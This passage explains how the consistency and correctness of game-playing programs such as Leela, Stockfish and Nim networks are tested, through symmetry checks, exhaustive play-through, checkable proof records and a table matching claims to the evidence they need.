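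Four checks test whether the chess program Leela evaluates positions consistently. A position without pawns or castling keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected. Any position keeps its value when the two players swap places. A forced move can't change the value, because the player had no choice. Leela's recommended move should hardly change it. The table shows how often Leela's evaluations, which range from −1 to 1, differed.

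| Check | Positions | Differ by more than 0.05 | Differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Players swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large differences were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate dropped to 0%, because the move allowed White to force mate.

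Eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that cause the largest differences. It found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

Later tests show how much consistency depends on search depth. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that found inconsistencies in the chess engine Stockfish when it looked only ten single moves ahead. Researchers who repeated the study with deeper searches found Stockfish much more consistent. Hu and colleagues tested six general-purpose language models on 500 pairs of rotated positions. Even the best model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs, and the models often called the rotated positions illegal.

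Nim has similar checks. Swapping the contents of two heaps doesn't change the winner, and neither does adding two equal heaps, since they cancel. On the seven-heap board, each collection of heap sizes appears in about 30 different orders on average, which gives many pairs of positions to compare.

A program can pass such checks and still be wrong. Reordering the heaps won't expose a program that rates every position as winning, and it won't expose the two-heap flaw either. A much stronger check compares each position with those one move away. Every position that the value network rates as winning must have a move to one it rates as losing, and a position it rates as losing must have no such move. If this holds for every position and the empty board is rated as losing, working backwards from the end of the game proves that every evaluation is correct. On seven heaps, this means evaluating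 645,120 positions and comparing about 15.8 million moves, without calculating a nim-sum.

### Following every line of play

To prove that a program is a champion when it moves first, a researcher can start from the starting position and follow the program's choice on its own turns and every legal move on the opponent's. The program passes if it wins every line of play. If it chooses moves at random, the researcher has to follow every move it might make.

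The program's own moves limit how many positions need checking. If it opens the seven-heap game by taking eleven counters from the heap of 13, at most 138,240 positions can still arise, about a fifth of the game's 645,120. To test whether the program is an expert, the researcher has to check all 645,120. With 100 simulations per move, that takes about 65 million network evaluations, or roughly two hours at 10,000 per second.

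Garrido Merchán's three-heap Nim network passed a complete check of this kind. The largest game Garrido Merchán checked exhaustively has 104,399 positions, while Connect Four has about 4.5 trillion. The same machine would need more than 11,000 years to test a program on every Connect Four position with 800 simulations per move.

### Solvers that return a proof

A solver can also return a record that someone else can check without trusting the solver. To prove that a position is losing, the record has to give a reply to every possible move and show that each reply leads to another losing position. This is the record for heaps of 1, 2 and 3:

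| Position | Opponent moves to | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| | [1,1,3] | [1,1] |
| | [1,3] | [1,1] |
| | [1,2,2] | [2,2] |
| | [1,1,2] | [1,1] |
| | [1,2] | [1,1] |
| [2,2] | [1,2] | [1,1] |
| | [2] | empty board |
| [1,1] | [1] | empty board |

A checker needs only the rules of the game. It confirms that the record lists every opponent move, that every reply is legal, and that every reply leads to the empty board or to another position in the first column. Because the counters run out, the player who follows these replies takes the last counter. Nine replies are enough here if the order of the heaps is ignored.

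For large games, a record that proves perfect play case by case becomes enormous unless a general argument can replace the cases. Bouton's proof provides such an argument for Nim, covering every board in two short steps.

A proof about a game doesn't show that a network trained separately on that game plays perfectly. The proof covers the program only if the replies recorded in it are the program's own moves, or if the program looks up its moves in that record, in which case it no longer needs the network.

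### The least evidence for each claim

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It beats the best people | A match against top players, long enough to rule out luck, with the search settings stated |
| It is hard to exploit | Failed attacks by new adversaries trained against the final version, with their budgets stated |
| It errs in less than 0.3% of a stated kind of position | An oracle finds no errors in 1,000 independent random positions of that kind |
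| Its network knows the game without search | Oracle tests of the policy and value networks alone, with separate value scores for winning and losing positions |
| It can't be beaten from a winning start | Every opponent reply followed to the end of the game, or a checked proof that uses the program's moves |
| It plays optimally everywhere | An oracle comparison in every legal position, or a proof that covers them all |
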